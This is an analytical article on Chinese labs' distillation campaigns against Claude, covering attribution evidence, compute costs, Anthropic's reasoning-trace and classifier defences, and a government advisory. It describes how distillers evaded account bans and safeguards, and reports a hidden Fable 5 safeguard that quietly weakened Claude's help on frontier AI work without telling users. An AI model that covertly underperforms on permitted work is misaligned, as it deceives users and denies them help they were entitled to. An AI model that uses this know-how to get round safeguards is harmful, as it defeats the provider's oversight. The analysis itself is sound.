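Shared payments and synchronised traffic show that one operator controls a group of accounts, but the operator may be a proxy service with many clients. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all the traffic from these accounts to Alibaba would have meant blaming it for its competitors' requests. The metadata is better evidence because it points to named people, although Anthropic hasn't said which details it used.

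In September Anthropic again claimed "high confidence" in its attributions. It wrote less about how it had traced the accounts and more about what the labs were doing, including which Qwen models Alibaba had trained on the results and why Zhipu's staff had switched from one Claude model to another. It didn't explain how it knew this, but one likely source is the labs' use of Claude as a programming assistant on the same projects. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which exposed the project to Anthropic. Such evidence would be very hard to explain innocently, but Anthropic hasn't published any of it.

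### How heavily the labs used each account

Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of how the operators worked. The September report doesn't give a total number of accounts for Alibaba, so only that campaign's busiest day can be compared.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: three labs together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Period not given |
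| June: Alibaba, 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 | About 26 |
| September: Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | About 860 |
| September: Moonshot's forwarded requests, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | About 6 |
| September: Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |
| September: Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 | About 280 |

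Anthropic probably counted the Zhipu accounts and exchanges over the same ten days, and the Zhipu row is based on that assumption. The row includes only the exchanges that Anthropic tied directly to extracting reasoning traces.

The average number of requests per account rose by about 70 per cent between February and June. The labs in February differed from one another by far more than that, so the rise does not show that the labs had learned to get more out of each account before Anthropic banned it. Moonshot, for example, sent its 3.4 million requests through "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 for each.

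This kind of average also depends on both how heavily an operator used each account and how long the account lasted. Alibaba's average of 1,150 exchanges per account could mean 26 a day for the full 45 days or, at the pace of its busiest day, accounts that lasted little more than a day each. Anthropic hasn't published how long the accounts lasted, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

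Moonshot's forwarded requests came to about six per account per day, which is light use. Even Alibaba's rate of 26 is normal for a programmer with a coding agent, which sends a new request at every step of a task. Much of this traffic would have looked normal one account at a time, so Anthropic could recognise it only by linking the accounts to each other.

### What others confirm and what the accused say

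Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic has published no request logs, account lists or network addresses for any of the distillation campaigns, though it does publish such details for other kinds of misuse. For example, the September report lists web domains, a server address and app names for a Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold these details for distillation, since the labs are still trying to distill its models and would learn which traces to hide. But readers then have to trust a company that sells the product in question and wants the government to act.

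Anthropic's competitors have made similar accusations. OpenAI warned American lawmakers in a February memo that DeepSeek was trying to replicate the models of leading American companies, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Google also accused Chinese companies of coordinated harvesting that month, as Uren notes. These companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, but they keep separate records and are unlikely to have all misread their own traffic in the same way.

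The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency backed Anthropic's accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. They wrote that Chinese developers had been distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The agencies also wrote that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which doesn't require stolen cards.

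Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's list includes all of these except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. The differences suggest that the agencies did more than copy Anthropic's findings, although they probably relied partly on what American AI companies told them.

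The accused companies have said almost nothing. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. Although silence isn't an admission, especially from companies that face possible sanctions, none of the three disputed a number, a date or an account on these occasions.

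Chinese officials have responded on behalf of the accused companies with two arguments that don't fit together very well. The first is that Chinese AI companies made their own progress. Officials argued this in July, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), and in September foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's "self-reliance and strength". The second, from the commerce ministry, is that American companies distil too. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that the ministry repeated this argument in September and also alleged double standards.

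Neither argument answers the charge that the labs used false accounts and stolen cards.

### Did Moonshot distil Fable to make K3?

In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3, a more specific accusation than any of Anthropic's. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios offered no proof and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the models' release dates allowed for such distillation. In April, before K3, the State Department had told its diplomats to draw attention to the theft of American AI technology by Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to a cable described by Acharya and Chiacu (2026), in *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*.

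Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, based his defence entirely on the dates. He wrote on X that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so for the accusation to be true, Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in a record 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted his post alongside AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

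Xian did not mention that Fable 5 had already been available briefly in June. The US government restricted it on 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions. Moonshot therefore had a brief opportunity in June and about two weeks in July before it unveiled K3 on 16 July.

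Moonshot also wouldn't have had to train the whole model in that time. Developers usually add a teacher model's answers late in training, after the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. A lab with a nearly finished model could collect a few hundred thousand answers and train on them within two weeks, though it would be a rush and the data could improve only the last stage of training.

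Anthropic's September report is better evidence than the timing, and it doesn't support Kratsios's claim. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, a period that includes the weeks before K3's release. It said the campaigns targeted Opus, an older and less capable family of Claude models than Fable. It also wrote that only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or a model of its class. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, whose staff wanted Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards interfered.

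So Anthropic, which had its own logs and seven weeks to study them, did not repeat the government's claim. Kratsios may still be right. Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, whose traffic Anthropic would not have recognized as Moonshot's, and the government may have intelligence that it hasn't released. But the published evidence better supports the accusation that Moonshot collected large numbers of answers from Opus while it was finishing K3. Anthropic says that Moonshot trained its models on such material, but doesn't say that K3 was one of them. Xian's joke about the 15 days doesn't answer the accusation about Opus, which had been available for much longer.

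### Does the Chinese state back the campaigns?

The best public support for Amodei's claim of state backing came six weeks after he made it, when the three American agencies judged in their September advisory that the Chinese companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is weaker than Amodei's claim, because a government can know about something without backing it, and the agencies said even awareness was only likely.

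Writing about Russian hackers, Uren describes a spectrum that runs from operations a state directs to criminals with no connection to it. In between are groups that a state protects or encourages because their crimes suit it. If the American agencies are right, the Chinese campaigns belong somewhere in the middle. China's commerce ministry has since threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against the companies, which fits that reading.

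Anthropic's disclosures contain no evidence that a government ordered or funded the distillation. The activity they describe looks commercial. The labs compete with one another, buy data from vendors and use a grey market that ordinary customers pay for. Copying a better model would save each lab money on research, which is reason enough to do it without government direction.

Some details in the September report suggest that the Chinese government was not running these campaigns, since it would probably not have let the labs send its military and police data to an American company. Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude from a user whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese army. The user, who thought they were talking to Kimi, supplied surveillance records of one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek forwarded requests from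 engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force.

The same cases suggest that people who work for China's army and police already use these companies' products, and so stand to benefit from whatever the labs learn from Claude.

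## How much does distillation help a rival catch up?

Distillation makes it much cheaper to improve an existing model but does little to reduce the cost of building one. In his Anthropic post, Amodei claimed that distillation is "much more compute-efficient" than training from scratch, but this holds only for improving an existing model. He also claimed that distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier but no closer. Chinese models are roughly that far behind, but nobody has shown how much further behind they would be without distillation.

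### What it costs to train on 151 million exchanges

Researchers estimate the computing power that a training run needs with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the model, which gives the 6. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N counts only the active ones.

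The largest campaign in Anthropic's September report was Alibaba's, at over 151 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed an average of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he analysed Anthropic's February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* At that length, Alibaba's exchanges would have contained between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

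Suppose the student has 50 billion active parameters and its developer pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens. Both numbers are plausible for a large model. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, then takes 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 6 × 10²⁴. Training once on all of Alibaba's tokens takes 8 to 19 per cent as many operations. The student's size doesn't affect this percentage, because the parameter count is the same in both calculations.

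The true percentage is probably lower, because exchanges with a coding agent repeat a lot of text. The agent works in steps and typically resends the whole conversation at each one. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the 50 exchanges contain 1,275,000 tokens in total, or about 25,000 each. But the finished transcript is only 50,000 tokens long, and a trainer needs to use it only once. At 1,000 new tokens per exchange, Alibaba's campaign would yield 151 billion tokens, and training on them would cost less than 1 per cent as much as pretraining.

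| Training data | Tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed pretraining run | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Alibaba's exchanges at 25,000 tokens each | 3.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
| Alibaba's exchanges at 10,000 tokens each | 1.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10²³ | 8% |
| Alibaba's exchanges at 1,000 new tokens each | 151 billion | 4.5 × 10²² | 0.8% |
| Olmo 3's example answers | 20 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |

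The last row gives a sense of scale for the amount of data Alibaba collected. Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of example answers, and he thought a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. The lowest estimate for Alibaba is more than seven times the size of Olmo's set. The highest is nearly 200 times its size, so a lab with that much data would probably discard most of it.

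Anthropic said in October that it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That roughly fits Lambert's assumption about the size of the traffic, but it is weaker evidence of how much was useful for training, since the total includes repeated text. The 151 million exchanges also include Alibaba's other uses of Claude, such as building internal systems.

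### What the formula leaves out

Alibaba had to pretrain a Qwen model before it could improve the model with Claude's answers. In the example above, the lab uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining whether or not it distils. Distillation can save only some of the computation that comes afterwards. Amodei's comparison of distillation with "training models from scratch" makes the saving look larger than it is for a lab that wants a frontier model, because such a lab has to do both.

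Much of the cost of later training now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Lambert points out that producing these attempts takes most of the computing power, and that they have to come from the model being trained, so a lab can't use Claude's instead. Claude can still grade the attempts, as Anthropic says it did for DeepSeek. Lambert doubted that DeepSeek had used this grading during a live training run, because it had spread its requests over so many accounts. Even with Claude grading, a lab needs its own chips to produce the attempts.

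Failed experiments add to the cost of distillation, but the formula covers only the run that worked. Lambert writes that answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. A lab has to find out which answers help, how to filter them and how to mix them with its other data, and each trial takes computing power.

But the formula also leaves out a large cost that the lab avoids, because Claude generates the answers on computers that Anthropic pays for. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If Claude has three times as many active parameters as the student, generating each token takes about as much computing as training the student on it. Lambert's team used millions of hours of processor time to generate data for Olmo 3, and got that time through research grants because it couldn't have afforded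 the hardware.

Lambert therefore describes distillation as a way to get more computing power. A lab that can't buy enough chips can buy a model's answers instead, and he thinks getting into a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of processors. This supports Amodei's argument better than the comparison with training from scratch does. Distillation lets a Chinese lab use American chips without importing any, which is what Amodei meant when he said that it partly evades the chip controls.

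### Full reasoning traces and summaries

An answer's value for distillation depends partly on how much of the teacher model's reasoning comes with it. Anthropic tested this for its October 2026 post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which a model has to repair software and the repair has to pass tests. Wallstreetcn reported that a student model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, while one trained on summaries of them scored 71.8 per cent.

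The student that saw only summaries failed 141 problems, and the one that saw full traces failed 98. That difference of 43 is too large to plausibly be due to luck in which problems the test contains. So the full traces were clearly worth having, and it makes sense that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all tried to get them.

The experiment is less informative about how much a student gains from Claude overall, because that depends on the student's score before training. Wallstreetcn's account doesn't include that score, the name of the student model or the amount of data. If the student began at 70 per cent, it learned almost nothing from the summaries and a moderate amount from the full traces, so a company could prevent most of the benefit by hiding its traces. If it began at 40 per cent, the summaries alone accounted for nearly four-fifths of the improvement, and most of the benefit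 would remain even with the traces hidden.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a similar result in November. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Both companies hide their models' full traces from customers, so both have an interest in showing that the traces matter, but their separate experiments agree, which is better evidence than either result alone.

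Other researchers have found that the advantage can disappear. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students that started from summaries ended up reasoning as well as those that started from full traces. If that is generally true, hiding the traces raises a rival's costs but does little to limit what its model can eventually do.

### Which abilities benefit most

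Lambert argues that the benefit of distillation varies widely between abilities. A lab with no way of its own to train a model for a task can improve very quickly by collecting answers from the best model at that task, while a lab that already has good methods and data gains much less. In February, he thought Claude was unusually valuable to distill for agentic work because no other model quite matched Opus 4.6 at it. He expected that advantage to shrink within months, as it had in mathematics, where many models are now good enough to learn from.

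He also thinks most distillation is fairly mundane. Labs use a strong model to clean up, sort and rewrite data they already have, and may generate many tokens to get a few good ones. Several models can do this job, so a lab that loses access to one can switch to another with little loss of quality. Stopping all distillation of Claude, but not of other models, would mainly affect the abilities in which Claude is well ahead.

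Lambert judged from Anthropic's February figures that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough exchanges to improve their models meaningfully after pretraining. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He still didn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities, and doubted that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

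Anthropic's later disclosures make part of this assessment out of date. Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's campaign because it was so small, but DeepSeek sent 80 times as many requests in two weeks of July as Anthropic had counted in February. His more general warning, that the number of exchanges is a crude measure of their effect, has held up better. The September report gives much larger numbers but doesn't measure how much any Chinese model improved.

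*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study by the AI company CTGT, is a good reason to want such measurements. The researchers trained American open-weight models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the models became better at financial reasoning. But a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one trained on DeepSeek's. In that case the improvement came from the extra training, and the stronger teacher added nothing the test could detect.

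This was a narrow test of one subject, and CTGT uses the results to promote its own financial models. Learning to use software over hundreds of steps may depend much more on a good teacher model. Still, to show that Claude's answers caused a student model's improvement, an experiment has to include a student trained on its own answers.

### Does a student inherit the teacher's safeguards?

A student model learns from the answers a lab chooses to collect. If the lab collects only Claude's work on software, the training data contains no examples of Claude declining to help someone make a pathogen. A lab that did receive refusals would probably delete them, since they are useless for teaching a model to write code. Some of Claude's protections are separate programs that Anthropic runs on its own servers to check requests and answers, and a student model can't learn these by imitating Claude's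 text.

The CTGT study tests this reasoning in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues wrote 76 pairs of prompts, each matching a question that is politically sensitive in China with a comparable one that isn't. DeepSeek V4 Flash was 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions. The American models trained on its outputs picked up its skill in finance but were no more censored than before.

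Political censorship differs from a safeguard against weapons, but the mechanism is probably similar. Anthropic's February description of protections "stripped out entirely" is misleading if the student model never had them. The American student models in the study kept the behaviour they had before distillation. A Chinese lab's model would likewise have whatever safeguards the lab itself had trained into it.

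Anthropic made a more careful claim in October, when it wrote that labs have in practice released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". This criticises the labs but allows that a lab could distil a model and then make it safe. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says, with similar caution, that the original developer's guardrails "do not necessarily transfer". It also cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training, which would be worse than failing to copy the guardrails.

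The danger is that a lab's models become more capable faster than the lab makes them safe. Distillation can cause this, especially when a lab targets hazardous skills, as Anthropic says Zhipu did with cybersecurity. But a lab that developed the same abilities itself and neglected safety would create the same danger.

### What Chinese documents show

Some of the best evidence about how Chinese developers use American models comes from their own publications. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (November 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Chinese companies now sell or build software that automates it, and specialist workers prepare the training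 material.

Three of the papers show how the method has developed. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, to teach a smaller model to organise such teams.

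A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, then reuse that answer in training as often as they like.

These examples are good evidence that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers don't consider it shameful, but weaker evidence about the campaigns Anthropic describes. The teachers in all three papers are OpenAI models that were well behind the frontier by mid-2026, and Alibaba had about 14,000 times as many exchanges with Claude as the Shanghai researchers had examples (10,750). Publishing a method and naming the teacher is also very different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. The documents also don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without American answers.

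The government documents have a similar limitation. They encourage distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use, particularly in manufacturing, but don't tell companies to distil American models. A factory that distils Qwen into a small model for inspecting parts would be following the policy.

Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped China catch up. An American official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave, and neither offered a way to check it.

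### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed American frontier models by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. That is a little more than Amodei's "few months", but a three-year average doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed recently. American agencies say that Chinese developers have been distilling American models since at least late 2024, so comparing the gap before and after that date would be more informative. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because Chinese labs were also improving in other ways.

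The strongest indirect argument for the importance of distillation is that Chinese labs get close to American performance with far less computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI and China about 14 per cent. It also cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain the Chinese labs' performance. Brookings is right to say "partly", because the national totals include computers that serve customers as well as those that train models, and are divided among many companies. For a single training run, China's best labs may have much more than the fifth of their American rivals' computing power that the totals suggest.

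Moonshot ranked Kimi K3 behind the best American models overall, although the gap looked very small in July and Axios wrote that K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Lambert thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks generally makes them look somewhat closer than they are. Narrow tests can also be very misleading about overall ability. For example, on one test of financial reasoning, CTGT's version of a much smaller open-weight model scored 83.6 per cent, against 81.9 per cent for K3, at less than a hundredth of the cost per question.

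We don't know how much progress Chinese labs would have made without distillation. Just Security, which wants sanctions on the labs, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. The companies' own defences may provide a better test. If Anthropic and its competitors cut off most of the supply of model outputs and Chinese progress then slows by several months, Washington's view will look much stronger. The release delays at Chinese labs in late 2026 are too recent, and have too many other possible causes, to settle the question.

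### Why distillation alone probably won't put China ahead

Amodei's claim that distillation can't take China past the United States is plausible, but imitation itself doesn't impose a strict limit, because distilled models sometimes outperform the "teacher" models they learn from. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic. A version of Claude Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model, was at one time better than the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting reasoning traces, likewise cites earlier work as showing that distilled models have matched and occasionally surpassed their teachers.

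A lab can train a student model to outperform its teacher by checking the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher solves a certain programming problem 30 per cent of the time. If the lab asks for ten solutions, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is right, and automatic tests can identify it. A student trained only on the solutions that pass may learn to solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. The method works much less well for tasks such as writing a research plan, where automatic tests can't check the answer.

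Overtaking one teacher is easier than overtaking the frontier, though. A Chinese lab can distil only the models that American companies let customers use, and those companies often have better models that they haven't yet released. The lab can start collecting answers within a day of a release, as MiniMax did, but it still needs time to gather them, train on them and release the result, while the Americans continue to work on the next model. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying too much on distillation could also stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

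To get ahead, a lab would have to add abilities that no available teacher model has, mostly through its own research and reinforcement learning. That takes a lot of computing power, and Chinese labs have less of it than American ones. Lambert therefore thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the American frontier, but he rejects the idea that distillation makes this impossible. If Chinese labs got as many advanced chips as their American rivals, they could use distillation to catch up quickly and their own training to go further.

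## How far can AI companies stop it themselves?

AI companies can make their own models much harder to distil, but distillers may then just switch to a competitor's. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers were harvesting from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. By early December, Chinese developers had reportedly turned to Google's Gemini.

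### Anthropic's defences

In February, Anthropic said it was using automated detection, sharing intelligence with other companies, and checking applicants for education, security research and start-up accounts more strictly. The campaigns grew despite these measures, and Anthropic's September count of exchanges was about twelve times its February count.

The defences Anthropic described on 12 October mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces, which the company thinks distillers want more than the final answers. Wallstreetcn divides these defences into three layers.

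The first layer limits access to the traces. Claude's API returns each trace as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software sends the block back with its next request so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. A feature called preserved thinking checks that the block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error, or discards the block if the developer has chosen that option.

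According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, the rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. On some models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use the block.

The second layer is a classifier, a program that checks traffic for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. It works in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains this design for an earlier system built against other kinds of misuse. The first stage takes little computing power and screens everything. A slower, more accurate second stage examines only what the first one flags, so the first stage can wrongly flag a lot of traffic without blocking anyone.

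If the first stage flagged 5 per cent of legitimate requests and the second cleared 98 per cent of those, Anthropic would block only 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests and run the expensive second check on about one request in twenty. Anthropic says its distillation classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests.

The third layer penalises repeated attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, but only if that safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent.

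Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, Wallstreetcn reports. Banning an account quickly greatly limits what it can collect. At the pace of Alibaba's busiest day, an account would collect about 70 exchanges in two hours and about 26,000 in a month. The number of bans is less impressive, since a single proxy network in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed that month, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

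### What fell by 90 to 99 per cent?

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic made the measurement itself and calls the result "early evidence".

Stopping 90 per cent of the data lets through ten times as much as stopping 99 per cent. If the same percentages applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would get through. The higher figure exceeds the total for MiniMax's entire campaign in the February disclosure.

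Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic saw all of it. If it now sees 5 units but misses another 20, it will report a fall of 95 per cent when the true fall is 75 per cent. Anthropic may have underestimated Alibaba's campaign in June. Still, the true fall would be small only if distillers were taking most of their old volume unnoticed, which seems unlikely so soon after Anthropic had studied their methods closely.

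A rival that harvests less of Claude's reasoning also doesn't necessarily learn much less. Distillers can still collect Claude's answers, and in Anthropic's experiment a student model trained on summaries of the reasoning did only moderately worse than one trained on the full traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* warns that tests run immediately after distillation can give "a false sense of security".

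The largest campaigns Anthropic has disclosed took place before the defences were complete. Alibaba's ran from May to July, preserved thinking began on 31 August, and Anthropic published its results six weeks later. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the defences would work against a campaign of that size by a wealthy lab that had spent months adapting to them, and even less for a campaign that sought only ordinary answers.

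### How many flagged requests are legitimate?

A false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent sounds negligible, but the number of innocent people it affects depends on how rare distillation is. Let r be the share of requests that are illicit, s the share of illicit requests that the classifier catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of flagged requests that are legitimate is then

f(1 − r) / [ f(1 − r) + sr ]

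Suppose one request in 1,000 is illicit, the classifier catches 90 per cent of those, and its false-positive rate is exactly 0.1 per cent. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are illicit and the classifier catches 900. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. About 53 per cent of the flagged requests are therefore legitimate.

The answer changes a lot with the first assumption:

| Illicit requests | Caught, per million requests | Legitimate requests flagged, per million | Share of flags that are legitimate |
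|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

If distillation is ten times as common among new accounts, the same rule catches far more distillers there for each innocent customer it affects. This is a good reason to start with new accounts, as Anthropic did with preserved thinking.

It is also a good reason not to ban anyone over a single flag. If the errors are random, an account that sends 1,000 legitimate requests has a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, but only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being flagged five or more times. An account that sends mostly illicit requests would be flagged hundreds of times. Repeated flags are therefore much better evidence than a single one, and Anthropic's tighter usage limits depend on them.

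But the errors probably fall on some users more than others. A researcher who studies how models reason may send many requests that look like extraction, and could get flagged repeatedly for honest work.

### What the defences cost

Companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and making their products easy to use, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told senators in April. She was discussing misuse in general, and judged that the leading American companies had handled it with "mixed success".

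The burden of preserved thinking falls on developers whose software changes earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons. Many programs, for example, summarise the beginning of a long conversation to save space, or add and remove tools during a task. Anthropic offers replacements for these features, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. In the meantime, they can have the API discard the affected reasoning, though this can make Claude write many more tokens, which customers pay for. Customers do benefit when conversations stay unchanged, because these are cheaper and faster to process.

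Charging for blocked requests adds very little to the average customer's bill. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a legitimate customer pays for about one wrongly blocked request in every thousand. The charge is harder to defend when a customer's normal work keeps triggering the classifier, because that customer pays repeatedly for Anthropic's mistakes.

Customers also lose access to the model's reasoning. O'Shei, writing about OpenAI's similar restrictions, objects that customers pay for this text and need it to supervise AI agents, since it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. His objection is strongest for agents that can delete files or spend money. A summary may show that an agent has misunderstood its task, but it can also leave out a crucial step.

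Anthropic's main cost is the revenue it lost by declining to sell trillions of tokens to distillers. At $12 per million tokens, roughly the price of its mid-range models in July, a trillion tokens would bring in $12 million, or less if much of the text was repeated and qualified for a discount. Anthropic can afford that, but a smaller provider with fewer legitimate customers may find it much harder to turn such business away. Anthropic admits that the incentives discourage providers from stopping distillation. Defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers, so it is easiest for a provider to do nothing.

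### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic got into trouble over a safeguard that customers couldn't see. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it announced that if its classifiers linked a request to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the model would hand the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

Fable's system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, described a fourth safeguard that the announcement had left out. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, Anthropic would make Claude less effective without telling the user.

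This hidden safeguard covered frontier AI development in general, including work that used no Claude outputs as training data. Some reports described it as a defence against distillation, but the system card doesn't support that. Distillation was one of the three areas where Anthropic promised to tell users. The confusion is understandable, since the hidden safeguard and the defences against distillation were both partly meant to stop competitors from breaking Anthropic's terms. Anthropic also had a broader worry about frontier AI development, that Claude could now help others develop dangerous AI faster.

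AI researchers were furious. They couldn't tell whether a bad answer reflected the model's limits or Anthropic's interference, and many safety researchers do work that resembles frontier development. Researchers also couldn't report mistakes they didn't know about, so Anthropic would have had less information to correct the safeguard.

Anthropic quickly apologised. In the statement that Willison (2026) posted on 11 June, it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build, while a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. Anthropic called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible, with Opus 4.8 taking over the affected requests. The change meant more false positives, at least at first.

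Three months later, the American government recommended something similar against distillers in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It urges companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the distiller gains less. This could work well against a lab that trains on the altered answers without noticing. But if half of the flagged requests are legitimate, half of the altered answers go to honest customers, who may use them in software or research. A company could reduce the harm by altering answers only for accounts with a long record of flags, although it could also just ban those accounts.

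The advisory also raises doubts about how well Fable's visible safeguard worked. The agencies repeated Michael Kratsios's accusation about Kimi K3, which Anthropic's September report doesn't support, and wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data. If they are right, a lot of distillation may have got past the safeguard. But they didn't say how much data Moonshot obtained, so it's hard to know how badly the safeguard failed, if it did.

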